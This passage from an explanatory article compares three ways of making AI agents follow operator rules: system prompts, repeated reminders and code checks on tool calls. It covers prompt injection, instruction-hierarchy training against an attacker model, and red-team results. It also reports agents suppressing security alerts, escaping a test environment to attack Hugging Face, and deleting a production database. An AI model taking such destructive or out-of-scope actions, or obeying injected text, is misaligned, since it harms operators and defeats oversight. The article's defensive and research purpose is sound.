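# In-band and out-of-band control of AI agents: system prompts, repeated instructions and checks on actions

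## How rules reach an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads text and outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. The program carries out the action and returns the result as more text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. The operator, meaning whoever deploys the agent, usually wants it to follow certain rules, and there are three common ways to arrange this. The operator can write a rule once, in the instructions that open the text. The program can insert the rule again as the work goes on. Or the program can check each action before it takes effect and block any that break the rule.

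Writing a rule down and repeating it are both in-band control, because the rule works only if the model reads the text and follows it. Checking actions is out-of-band control, because a separate program applies the rule regardless of what the model has read or concluded.

The rule "never send email outside the company domain" is useful for comparing ways of giving an agent rules. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), a study of how agents lose their rules during long tasks, opens with nearly the same rule. Sending a contract to an outside lawyer is ordinary, helpful work that only the company's policy forbids, so if an agent declines, the policy is almost certainly the reason. A rule against leaking a customer's social security number would be a worse test, since models often refuse to do so without any instruction.

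### One pass through the loop

Suppose an employee asks the agent to forward a draft contract to a lawyer at another firm. The harness, which is the ordinary program around the model, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read at this step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order of this text in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A system message, the tool definitions and the standing instructions come first, followed by details of the working environment and then the user's request.

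The harness sends all this to the model, which generates a reply. If the reply is a plain message to the user, the loop ends. Otherwise it contains a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is `send_email`, and the arguments are the lawyer's address, a subject line and the attachment.

So far the model has only requested that the email be sent. It has no connection of its own to a mail server, so the email goes out only when the harness runs the code behind the tool. The point between the request and its effect is the action boundary, and an out-of-band check on the email has to happen there.

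If the harness runs the call, it appends the call and its result ("message sent") to the context and queries the model again with the longer text. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, and he calls that whole exchange one "turn". In its developer documentation, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop. A reminder "every ten turns" only makes sense under Anthropic's definition, because a long task might finish within one of Bolin's turns.

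The model retains nothing from one pass to the next. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, which argues that the harness often affects performance on long tasks more than the choice of model does. On their account, the model has access only to the part of the agent's state that the harness puts into the context. So a rule from the first minute of a task can influence the two-hundredth step only if the harness includes it in the text for that step. Harnesses do a good deal of editing to turn an agent's raw history into the context it acts on. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) lists selection, truncation, summary, reordering and rewriting among the operations involved.

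### What fills the context, and what happens when it is full

Models process text as tokens, integers that stand for entries in a fixed vocabulary, typically short words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. One large file can take up thousands of tokens.

The system prompt contains the operator's instructions, which the harness places at the start of the context and sends with every call. This position gives it some authority. In OpenAI's interface, each item in the context has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. The roles, from most to least weight, are "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant", which marks the model's own earlier output. OpenAI's server supplies the topmost system message itself, and the harness's instructions come shortly after it. A role is still a label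 on text that indicates which instruction should take priority when two conflict, and the model's training determines how reliably that happens.

Since the harness resends the whole history at each step, the total amount of text it sends grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Prompt caching removes much of the computation this would require. The provider stores its computation for the beginning of a context, reuses it when the next context begins identically, and charges less for the reused part. The match must be exact from the first token, so changing one word of the system prompt makes the cache unusable from that word onwards. Bolin explains that when the user changes a permission setting during a conversation, Codex avoids this where possible by adding a new message at the end instead of editing the old one. Repeating a rule also preserves the cache if the harness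 appends the repeated rule to the end.

Caching does not stop the context window from filling up. Before the window is full, the harness makes room through compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary or drops them. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way. It advises them to keep lasting rules in a project file called CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's harness inserts again with every request. A system prompt is generally safe from compaction because many harnesses preserve it whole. Chen found that the rules damaged by compaction had arrived by other routes, such as a user's message or a stored memory.

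### Where the terms come from

The terms "in-band" and "out-of-band" come from telephone engineering. Exchanges have to send each other signals showing when a call starts and ends and which number the caller wants. For most of the twentieth century, they sent these signals on the same channel as the conversation (Ritchie and Menard, 1978, *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*). One system switched a single tone on and off to show the state of a line. Another used pairs of tones, drawn from a set of six, to represent digits and control signals. Dahlbom and Ryan (1978), in a companion article with the same main title, describe most signalling up to that time as "in-band", meaning that the control tones were within the frequency range used for the customer's voice.

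The US telephone network carried voices and commands on the same channel, so anyone who could produce the right tone could give it commands. The best-known tone, 2,600 hertz, signalled changes of state within the network, according to CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how John Draper noticed in the 1960s that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound for free calls. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained as long as voices and commands shared a channel.

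The remedy was to separate the signalling from the circuits that customers used. In May 1976 the Bell System connected an exchange in Madison, Wisconsin, to one in Chicago with a data link that carried the signalling between their processors. A later system on the same principle, Signalling System 7, became a telephone standard in the 1980s. After that, the switching equipment would not respond to a caller whistling down the line.

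Security was only one of the reasons telephone engineers gave for moving away from in-band signalling, though people usually describe the change as a security measure. Ritchie and Menard's list of problems mentions fraud only alongside accidental interference. They also complained that in-band signalling was slow (a call over several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect), could convey few kinds of signal, and needed expensive equipment at both ends of every voice channel. In the 1940s, engineers were already developing out-of-band signalling for individual trunks, with the signals outside the voice band, so the term did not originally require a separate line. People now use it more loosely to mean a control path that ordinary traffic cannot reach, and they have carried this sense over to AI.

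A language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the text of every email and web page it opens as one stream of tokens. An attacker can put an instruction in an email and hope that the model follows it, a technique called prompt injection. This is similar to whistling a control tone into a telephone line. Telephone companies could separate control signals from speech, but Schneier on Security argues that nobody can yet do the same inside a language model, because its usefulness depends on the data it reads changing what it does.

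An operator can also put a control outside the model's context. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) use "out-of-band" for a policy that a program enforces at a trusted boundary around the agent's tools, outside the agent's reasoning. This separation is less complete than the one in telephone networks, where a new signalling network took the call-control signals off the voice line. A check at the tool boundary governs only what passes through it, and instructions and other text remain mixed in the model's context.

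### One rule in three forms

Let the company's domain be example.com. In the system prompt, the rule is a single line:

```
Never send email to an address outside example.com.
```

The harness sends this line near the start of every call. By the hundredth turn, the line is unchanged, and ninety-nine turns of files, search results and messages come after it.

To repeat the rule during the run, the operator adds a little code to the harness:

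```python
if turn % 10 == 0:
    context.append("Reminder: never send email to an address outside example.com.")
```

Every tenth turn, the harness adds a new copy of the rules to the end of the context, close to where the model generates its next reply. Programmers call this re-injection. Earlier copies stay in place until compaction removes them. A harness can also re-inject the rules after a particular event, such as a compaction.

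A check on the action looks like this:

```python
def before_send_email(call):
    for address in call.to + call.cc + call.bcc:
        domain = address.rsplit("@", 1)[-1].lower()
        if domain != "example.com":
            return deny("Recipient is outside example.com")
    return allow()
```

The harness runs this function after the model proposes an email and before the email is sent. The function compares whatever follows the last "@" in each recipient's address with the company's domain. The lawyer's address does not match, so the harness does not run the call. This happens whether or not the model has the rule in its context, and even if the model has read a malicious web page containing a persuasive reason to ignore it. However, the function covers only this one tool, and an agent that can also run shell commands may have another way to send mail.

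### Inserting text and blocking an action

The reminder above is in-band control, even though it is code that the harness runs without fail. A hook is code that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop, such as just before a tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook can allow an operation, block it, modify its input or inject text into the conversation. Readers often miss that the reminder is in-band partly because products offer both kinds of control through hooks, which makes it easy to assume that the agent cannot break any rule placed in one.

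Two of those options show the difference. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook can return a field called `additionalContext`. Anthropic explains that the harness wraps this string in a "system reminder" and adds it to the conversation, where the model reads it at the next request. If the model then proposes an email to the lawyer, the harness still sends it. A hook that runs before the tool call can instead return the decision "deny", which stops the call from executing.

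Inserted text is in-band, so its effect depends on how the model interprets it. Anthropic recommends writing it as plain statements of fact rather than commands, because text that resembles an out-of-band system command can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection. Claude may then show an operator's reminder to the user instead of treating it as context. A "deny" cannot fail this way because it does not depend on the model's interpretation.

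Anthropic's guide also says that hooks give "deterministic control", meaning that certain actions always happen without relying on the model to choose them. This is accurate, but a reminder hook guarantees only that the reminder is inserted, not that the model follows it.

A practical way to classify any mechanism is to ask whether the email would still go out if the model ignored the rule completely. It would if the rule were only a line in the system prompt or a reminder, however often the harness repeated it. The check would stop the email, but only if it ran before `send_email`. A hook that runs afterward can log or flag the message, but only once the lawyer has received the contract.

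Some mechanisms combine in-band and out-of-band control. When a hook denies a call, the model receives a rejection message and, Anthropic reports, typically tries another approach or says that it could not proceed. That message is in-band and may steer the agent's next step well or badly, but the call stays blocked either way. A hook can also pass the decision to a second model, which Anthropic suggests for decisions that call for judgement. The harness still enforces the decision, so the agent cannot overrule it by arguing. But an attacker who can get text into the second model's input may be able to mislead that model as well.

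### What the disagreement is about

People who rely on the system prompt believe that a capable model will follow a clear rule placed there, in the most authoritative part of its context, and that further machinery mostly adds overhead and clutter. Others repeat their rules because they think that in a long run early text ends up far back in the context or is lost in summaries, so a rule has to be repeated close to when the agent acts. People who check actions believe that no wording can guarantee behaviour, and that a program should enforce any rule the operator decides must not be broken.

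Much of this depends on five questions. Does a rule that is still in the context lose force as other text accumulates, a supposed effect known as dilution? What happens to the rule when the harness summarises the history? How much overhead does repetition add once the context is long? What do checks on actions stop, and what gets past them? And which rules can anyone write as code? The email rule is easy to write as code because a program can check whether an address ends in example.com. There is no such field to check for a rule such as "do not send anything a client would find misleading".

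## The case for stating the rules once, in the system prompt

An operator who writes the email rule in the system prompt has to build nothing else, and the rule can cover more than a short program would. If the agent uploads the contract to a public file-sharing site, for example, the `before_send_email` check never runs. A model that understands why the rule exists can recognise that the upload breaks it too. The operator can help by writing down the purpose and the exceptions:

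```
Never send email to an address outside example.com. The aim is to keep
client documents inside the company, so do not send them out by other
routes either. You may confirm a meeting time with an outside guest if
you attach nothing. If you are unsure, ask the person who gave you the task.
```

A program could check a message for attachments, but deciding whether the message only confirms a meeting requires reading it. OpenAI wants its models to apply rules with this kind of judgement. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, the model should prioritise the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority.

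The operator can also change a written rule in a minute, and the new version applies from the next call. When ChatGPT suddenly kept bringing up goblins, OpenAI added a line to its system prompt banning the subject "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. In *Asking Nicely*, homosabiens uses this story to criticise OpenAI, which could not trace the fault and rebuild the system as engineers do after a plane crash. The criticism of the developer is fair, but it matters less to an operator, who usually cannot retrain the model and needs different behaviour today.

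Nor does the rule cost much to keep in place, because caching makes it cheap to resend and it usually survives compaction.

But because language is flexible, a model can also read too much into a rule. Jacqui Muller, a researcher at Belgium Campus iTversity, described an example from OpenAI in October 2026. Someone had instructed a coding agent not to send Slack messages. The agent later took this to include automated security alerts and directed another agent to suppress notifications to OpenAI's security team. Better wording might have prevented this, but the operator would have had to foresee the misreading.

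### How developers train models to rank instructions

A system prompt would be a weak control if anyone who could write to the agent could cancel the prompt's rules. Developers try to prevent this by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources of text in the context. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024. They put the system message at the top, the user's messages below it and the results of tool calls at the bottom.

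The Decoder's *OpenAI's new instruction hierarchy could make AI models harder to fool* describes two kinds of training examples. In some, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the levels of the hierarchy, and the model had to satisfy all the parts. In others, the instructions conflict. For example, the system message sets up an email assistant, and the user tells the model that it is now a greeting bot, which the model should ignore.

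OpenAI has since added a "developer" role between system and user, for the company that builds a product on its model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, define the resulting order precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all responses the model could give. Take the roles from most to least trusted, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then:

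```
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ    if at least one response is in both sets
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁         otherwise
```

The email rule forbids any response that sends mail outside example.com. If an employee asks the agent to email the contract to the outside lawyer, no allowed response satisfies the request, so the model should disregard the request. If the employee asks it to email the contract to the company's own legal team, many responses satisfy both the rule and the request, so the model should follow both.

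To apply this definition, the model must work out what counts as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an agent that opens an email after its system prompt has forbidden sharing project details outside the organisation. Depending on the context, the email can be plain information or an implied request to share those details. A model that relied only on the label "tool output" would miss the difference.

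Guo and colleagues teach the ranking through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each exercise contains a trusted message, an empty slot for a less trusted one, and a short Python program that grades the response. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), gives "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'" as an example of a trusted message.

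A second model, which has no safety guardrails, fills the slot. It drafts a message meant to make the first model break the rule, tests it and uses the grade to revise it, up to a fixed number of attempts. The first model then answers the final version several times, and training reinforces the answers that followed the rule. The attacks get harder as training goes on because the second model always works against the latest version of the first.

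A model could do well on many of these exercises by refusing anything that mentions a password. So Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model's helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

### What the training achieves

A program can grade every exercise in this training, but much of the appeal of a system prompt lies in rules that no program can grade. The case for it therefore depends on whether the training carries over to those rules. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and compared the original with the trained version, an internal model they call GPT-5-Mini-R.

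| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the higher-ranked rule, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Keeps the developer's rule when the user contradicts it | 83% | 95% |
| Keeps the system rule when the developer contradicts it | 86% | 86% |
| Resists injected instructions, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resists injected instructions, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
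| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The training carried over to these tests, several of which use conversations that are unlike the exercises and that only another language model can grade. It also slightly reduced the quality of ordinary chat. The 100% result is especially relevant to the email rule because that test includes attacks designed to make an agent send malicious emails.

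However, the attacks in that test were fixed in advance. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to break the models' rules and let them refine their attacks as they went. The bounties were usually $510. These people succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks they attempted against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, where they averaged 52 attempts per task. An operator whose agent reads email from strangers should give more weight to the 11.7% than to the perfect score. The employee who wants to send a contract to a lawyer is a much easier case, because nobody is trying to deceive the model.

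Similar training works on models from other developers. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to reason about which instruction takes priority before doing the task. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt, and rewarded the model for resolving the conflict correctly. The version published in 2026 reports a gain of about 20 percentage points on conflicting instructions across several model families.

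This evidence is incomplete for agents. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval, an earlier test covering tool output, supplies prewritten tool calls. The model does not choose a tool, run it and work from the result, as an agent does. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how an agent will behave a hundred steps into a real task.

The ranking is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that current methods assign authority through a few role labels that developers fix during training. A company might want its security department's rules to outrank a team leader's, but both sets have the same label if they are in the system prompt. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes training on five levels, including one for individual users' settings, but both sets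 of rules would still be in the operator's prompt.

### Security prompts in working agents

Training shows what a model can do with a rule, but an operator needs to know how much difference the wording makes. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, Roshan and Nagesh (2026) ran the same kinds of attack on a multi-agent coding assistant with and without about 500 tokens of security guidelines in every agent's instructions.

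Across more than 150 scenarios in which the attacker sent a single message, the success rate fell from 19.48% to 2.60%. About a page of text stopped most of the attacks that had worked, which is a strong argument for writing the prompt carefully. In 32 scenarios with several messages, the rate fell from 75% to 46.88%, or from 24 successes to 15. Even allowing for the small sample, this result is much less reassuring, because attackers who kept the conversation going still succeeded almost half the time. Roshan and Nagesh found that attackers adapted by disguising their requests as part of the assistant's normal work.

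*Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems* (2026) describes a smaller test in which an agent resisted two simulated attackers. One tried to extract its system prompt and internal web addresses, and the other demanded its access keys. An automated attempt to improve the prompt found nothing to fix. The paper credits the combination of a well-written prompt and a capable model. But each attacker had only three turns, and the results of Roshan and Nagesh suggest that prompts fail in longer conversations.

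*Beyond the Payload* (2026) is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this view. The researchers tested coding agents on projects containing files an attacker had tampered with. Security rules made the agents warn the user more often but did not significantly reduce the number of successful attacks, often because the warning came after the harmful code had run. An agent that failed the same way with the email rule would send the contract and then warn the user that the lawyer works elsewhere.

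A fall in successful attacks can also hide a loss of useful work. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates two possible effects of a stricter prompt. It might help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability), or it might just make the model refuse more of both (response bias). As the title indicates, the effect on response bias was larger. An operator who strengthens the email rule should therefore check that the agent still sends mail to colleagues.

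The largest effect on record comes from OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' propensity to compromise out-of-scope systems during a cyber evaluation could fall to less than one per cent of the baseline with its production Codex harness and system prompt. The harness and prompt changed together, so the experiments do not show how much the prompt contributed.

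### What an operator can rely on

OpenAI intends its models to follow an operator's instructions over those of users and tools, except where they conflict with a small set of hard rules that neither operators nor users can override. Most of its other policies are defaults that operators can change. So an operator who writes "never send email outside the company domain" in the system prompt can expect OpenAI's models to follow that rule even when an employee asks for an exception.

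That expectation is a goal of the training, and OpenAI does not guarantee it. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, describes itself as one part of a broader strategy that includes testing and monitoring. Anthropic's advice to use hooks for actions that must always happen implies a similar limit.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) argues that a strong enough system prompt would defeat many attacks before they began if the instruction hierarchy worked perfectly. The paper adds that, in practice, a model can give too much weight to the user's request and fail to follow the rule that should have overridden it. An agent can also break a rule when nobody is attacking. In April 2026, as Muller recounts, a coding agent running on Claude reportedly deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS, despite explicit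 instructions against destructive actions.

People who rely on the system prompt can accept all this and keep their position. A prompt changes the probability that an agent will take an action, and a good prompt with a well-trained model can make that probability very low, but not zero. Suppose a model follows the email rule in 99.9% of the situations that could lead it to break the rule, and that each situation is independent. Over 1,000 such situations, the chance of at least one forbidden email is about 63%. An operator might accept that risk for a rule about tone but not for a rule protecting clients' contracts.

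## The case for repeating the rules during the run

A model that follows the email rule 99.9% of the time on average may follow it almost perfectly in the first hour of a task and much less reliably in the third. Operators who repeat their rules believe that reliability often drops this way during long runs, because models give more weight to recent text than to text far back in the context.

Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes the problem from experience with OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. A system prompt tells the agent to run the tests after every edit, and for the first few turns it does. After 20 tool calls, when file contents and command output have accumulated, it stops running them, although the instruction is still in the context. Bui consistently observed such failures in sessions of more than 15 tool calls but gives no counts.

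The email agent could fail in the same way. After it has read forty files about the contract, the most recent text might be the employee's message asking it to get the draft to the lawyer by noon, while the rule against doing so is tens of thousands of tokens further back. A reminder repeats the rule next to the request.

Repeating the rules during a run is easy to set up. The operator only has to have the harness add some text, without retraining the model or writing the rule in a formal policy language. Zhang and colleagues collect cases in which changes to the harness alone had large effects. In one, new prompts, middleware and verification steps raised an agent's score on a test of terminal work from 52.8% to 66.5% with the same model, though nobody isolated the effect of reminders.

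The best argument for reminders is probably that they also work for rules that a program cannot check, such as the one against misleading a client. The harness can easily detect when the agent is writing to a client and repeat the rule at that moment.

### When to send the reminder

The simplest trigger for a reminder is a fixed number of turns, such as the ten used for the email rule above. But turns vary widely in length. Bui mentions that a single run of a test suite could add 30,000 tokens, so after ten turns the last reminder might be one page back or hundreds. Repeating the rule every 20,000 tokens, say, instead keeps that distance roughly constant.

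The harness can also repeat the rule after each compaction, in case the summary has dropped it. One way to do this is pinning, which leaves the rule out of the text to be summarized and re-inserts its exact wording afterward. Pinning does not help if the model starts following the rule less reliably before the context fills up.

All these schedules can deliver a reminder too late. If the agent starts on the lawyer's email just after a reminder about something else, it may send the contract before the next reminder arrives. Zhang and colleagues use the term "control lag" for the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and a correction reaching the model. Any lag is too long when the agent is sending an email, because a later correction can't unsend it.

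An event trigger avoids the wait. The harness might add the rule when an outside address first appears in the conversation, or when the agent proposes an email. The second of these has an awkward feature, which is that the model has already made its decision by the time the harness sees the call. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, a study of reminders for coding agents, describe a way round this. The harness treats the model's proposed action as a probe. If the action sets off the trigger, the harness discards it, inserts the reminder and asks the model again from the same point. For the email rule, that would look like this:

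```python
if call.name == "send_email" and has_outside_recipient(call) and not reminded:
    context.append("Reminder: " + email_rule)
    reminded = True                # reset for each new email
    call = ask_model(context)      # drop the first draft and ask again
```

If the model proposes the same email a second time, the harness sends it, so this is still in-band control.

If the rule has no exceptions, a harness that can detect an outside recipient should block the email. A reminder makes more sense when the rule has exceptions, such as the one for confirming a meeting time with an outside guest. The harness can then remind the model of the rule and its exception, and leave the judgement to the model, which can read the message.

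### Where to put it and how long to keep it

A harness can repeat a rule by adding text at the end of the context or by rewriting the beginning. Rewriting the beginning helps little, because the rule is still far from the model's next reply. It also invalidates the cache, so Ji (2025) recommends only adding to the end in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*.

The harness must also assign a role to the new text. OpenDev inserts most of its reminders as user messages. Bui argues that after 40 turns, another system message blends into background the model has partly forgotten, while a user message looks like a new event that needs a response. In early experiments, user messages produced "noticeably higher compliance rates", though Bui does not give the rates.

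Sending reminders as user messages is an awkward fit with the instruction hierarchy, which ranks user messages below the operator's instructions. It does no harm if the original rule stays in the system prompt and the reminder only points back to it, as in OpenDev. If an operator put the email rule only in user-role reminders, an employee's request for an exception would have the same authority as the rule. A reminder inside a tool result would rank even lower and could look like an injected instruction. Luo and colleagues place their reminders after the tool's response, never within it.

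Once the model has acted, the harness can leave the reminder in the history or remove it. Leaving it is simpler, but a reminder every ten turns produces ten copies by the hundredth turn. Luo and colleagues distinguish guidance that holds for the whole task from advice about a single decision. Their "turn-local" reminders apply only to the next decision, because advice about one failed test may be irrelevant or wrong a few turns later.

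The email rule holds throughout the run, so old copies of it stay true, but a more specific reminder can become false. Suppose the harness inserts "Do not send this contract, because the recipient is outside example.com" and the employee then asks the agent to send the contract to the company's own legal team. If the warning is still there, the agent may refuse an acceptable request.

### How to word it

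The operator could repeat the full policy, a short version, or only the part that applies to the next action:

```
Full policy:  Never send email to an address outside example.com. The aim is to
              keep client documents inside the company, so ... [and so on]

Short form:   Reminder: never send email outside example.com.

Next action:  This email has a recipient outside example.com. You may send it
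              only if it confirms a meeting time and has no attachment.
```

The full policy includes the purpose and the exceptions, but most of it is usually irrelevant, which is why Bui rejects re-inserting the whole system prompt every few turns. The short form leaves out the exception, so an agent that has read "never" ten times may refuse to confirm a meeting. The third version is the most useful to the model, but the harness has to identify the relevant rule.

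Bui's experience suggests that specific wording works better. OpenDev originally responded to every failed action with a generic message to try again. Bui reports that replacing this message with separate instructions for six types of error, such as to re-read a file that had changed, "substantially improved recovery rates", but again gives no figures.

The best wording may also change with the model. According to 2026 notes on Claude Code by the programmer Simon Willison, lists of things not to do can reduce the quality of the latest models' work. The email rule is a prohibition, so an operator might do better with "Send email only to example.com addresses". Willison's notes do not mention a test of that change.

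### Reminders and task lists in working products

Early versions of Claude Code had a tool for writing a to-do list and ticking off items. The model still often lost track of what it had to do, according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), so the developers added system reminders of its goal on a simple fixed schedule, once every five turns. Anthropic does not explain how it chose that interval.

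Manus, a general-purpose agent, has the model write its own reminders. For a complex task, it creates a file called `todo.md` and rewrites it as it works. Each rewrite puts the current plan at the end of the context, which Ji calls "reciting its objectives". A typical Manus task takes around 50 tool calls, which Ji considers enough for the model to drift off topic or forget earlier goals. Ji's account dates from July 2025. Schmid (2025) reports in a follow-up article, also titled *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, that the Manus harness has since changed.

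A task list is a risky place to keep a prohibition, however, because a model that writes its own list can reword the prohibition or drop it. If the list includes "email the draft to the lawyer" but omits the company policy that forbids it, each rewrite repeats the task and puts it closer to the model's next decision than the policy is. The operator would have to make sure that the policy stays on the list.

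After each round of tool calls, OpenDev runs eight detectors that check for situations in which its agents tend to go wrong, such as reading five or more files in a row, retrying an action that the user has refused, or declaring the work finished while items remain on the to-do list. When a detector fires, the harness adds a matching reminder just before the next call to the model.

OpenDev also limits how often each reminder can appear. The reminder about unfinished items appears at most twice, and reminders to recover from an error appear at most three times. After that, the harness accepts the model's decision. This limit is sensible for a coding assistant that might be right to stop, but it would let a sufficiently persistent agent break the email rule.

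### What experiments show

The published accounts of these products contain no controlled tests of their reminders. Two studies varied reminders directly, but neither tested a fixed rule like the email policy on an agent that uses tools.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used τ-bench, a set of simulated conversations between customers and shop or airline agents. The models they tested played the customers, each of whom had a goal such as exchanging a keyboard. The researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 in one condition and did not intervene in the other.

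To measure drift, they compared each model with GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the original goal. Let qₜ(y) be the probability that the tested model gives to a possible next token y at turn t, and pₜ(y) the probability that GPT-4.1 gives to it. The divergence is

```
Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) · log( qₜ(y) / pₜ(y) )
```

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. Another OpenAI model, o1, also scored each customer's replies from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the customer's goal and character.

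| Model | Divergence, without → with reminders | Score out of 5, without → with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

Two reminders reduced divergence by 6 to 12% and raised the scores by 16 to 27%. The gain in scores is worthwhile, but all three models are older open ones, and playing a customer is very different from handling a company's email.

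Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift levels off during a conversation instead of growing without limit, and that reminders lower the level at which it settles. They estimated this level by fitting a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

```
Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ        settling level = −a / b
```

With reminders, the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one, although the paper describes a consistent fall. The negative slope b seems to be weaker evidence than the researchers claim for a force pulling the model back towards its goal. If each turn's divergence were an independent random draw, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and b would be close to −1. Without reminders, the slopes for GPT-4.1 and the larger Llama model were −0.96 and −1.05.

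The finding that divergence stayed roughly level counts against the argument for repeating the rules, which assumes that behaviour gets worse as the run continues. But these conversations lasted only about ten turns, and the failures Bui describes appeared in sessions of more than 15 tool calls.

Luo and colleagues tested agents that do use tools, giving Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, real programming problems from three benchmarks, with up to 200 turns for each. After a tool result, the system used fixed rules to check for known errors, such as a failed search. If no rule matched, a second model decided whether the agent needed advice and inserted it only when at least 90% confident. Each reminder applied only to the next decision.

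These reminders raised the average share of problems solved from 36.6% to 39.2%. The researchers also tried guidance that stayed visible throughout the task, and combining it with the next-turn reminders worked better than either alone. However, they wrote the lasting guidance from the test results of an earlier failed attempt, so it contained new information. The next-turn reminders were mostly advice on how to recover from a mistake. Both could therefore help an agent for reasons other than repeating a rule it has already read.

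Nobody appears to have published a comparison of different reminder frequencies for agents that use tools, so an operator has little direct evidence for choosing between a reminder every five turns and one every twenty.

### Reminders that models ignore or follow too closely

Operators should not assume that a well-timed reminder will work. In a separate test on 200 programming tasks, Luo and colleagues waited for an error, inserted the matching reminder, and checked whether the agent then corrected or avoided the error. The original model did so only 45.8% of the time. These were hard cases, since the agent had already gone wrong, and a larger model might do better.

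More frequent reminders can make this worse. Bui found that the model ignores a reminder as noise when it appears on every turn. Bui added the limits because some early OpenDev reminders set off loops in which the agent kept responding to the reminder instead of continuing the task.

As Anthropic's models improved, Claude Code's repeated to-do reminders began to make Claude treat its plan as fixed, even when it had reason to change course. Anthropic replaced the to-do tool with one that lets the model alter and delete tasks. This problem is a good reason not to keep repeating a plan, but a much weaker reason not to repeat the email rule, which the agent is not supposed to revise.

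Ji raises a related concern about repetitive contexts. Language models imitate patterns in what they read, and Manus could start repeating similar actions when reviewing a batch of 20 CVs because the context was full of them. Ji's team responded by varying the wording and formatting of actions and results. An operator could vary reminders in the same way, but rewording a rule can weaken it. A model that reads both "never send email outside example.com" and "avoid emailing outsiders" may follow the second, which is weaker.

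Training can make models respond better to reminders. Luo and colleagues trained their model on successful coding runs and then on 2,000 examples of following reminders, which raised the share of reminders it acted on to 77.1%. They ultimately wanted to make reminders unnecessary, because reminders take up context and tie an agent's behaviour to a particular harness. After further training, the model solved 47.9% of the problems without reminders, compared with 39.2% for the original model with them. Some of that gain came from the ordinary coding examples, since training on those alone brought the average solve rate to 39.3%. These results are a strong argument against relying on reminders if a developer can retrain the model, but most operators can't.

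## The case for checking each action in code

An agent can read the email rule ten times and still try to send the contract to the lawyer. People who check actions in code expect this to happen sometimes, so they use code to block the email when it does. Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several security products at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Eric Johnson, a fellow at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, summarise this view as "The model is never the control." Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports their guidance, which they wrote with three AWS specialists for companies that already have agents running or in development. The pattern they consider most critical is "default-deny" for tool calls, in which a program refuses every call that no rule permits.

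They object to prompts because someone can talk a model out of following one. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, make the same point: "A prompt-only defense asks the attacked component to police itself." A function that compares two domain names avoids this problem because persuasive text can't change how it compares them.

### One email through a hook

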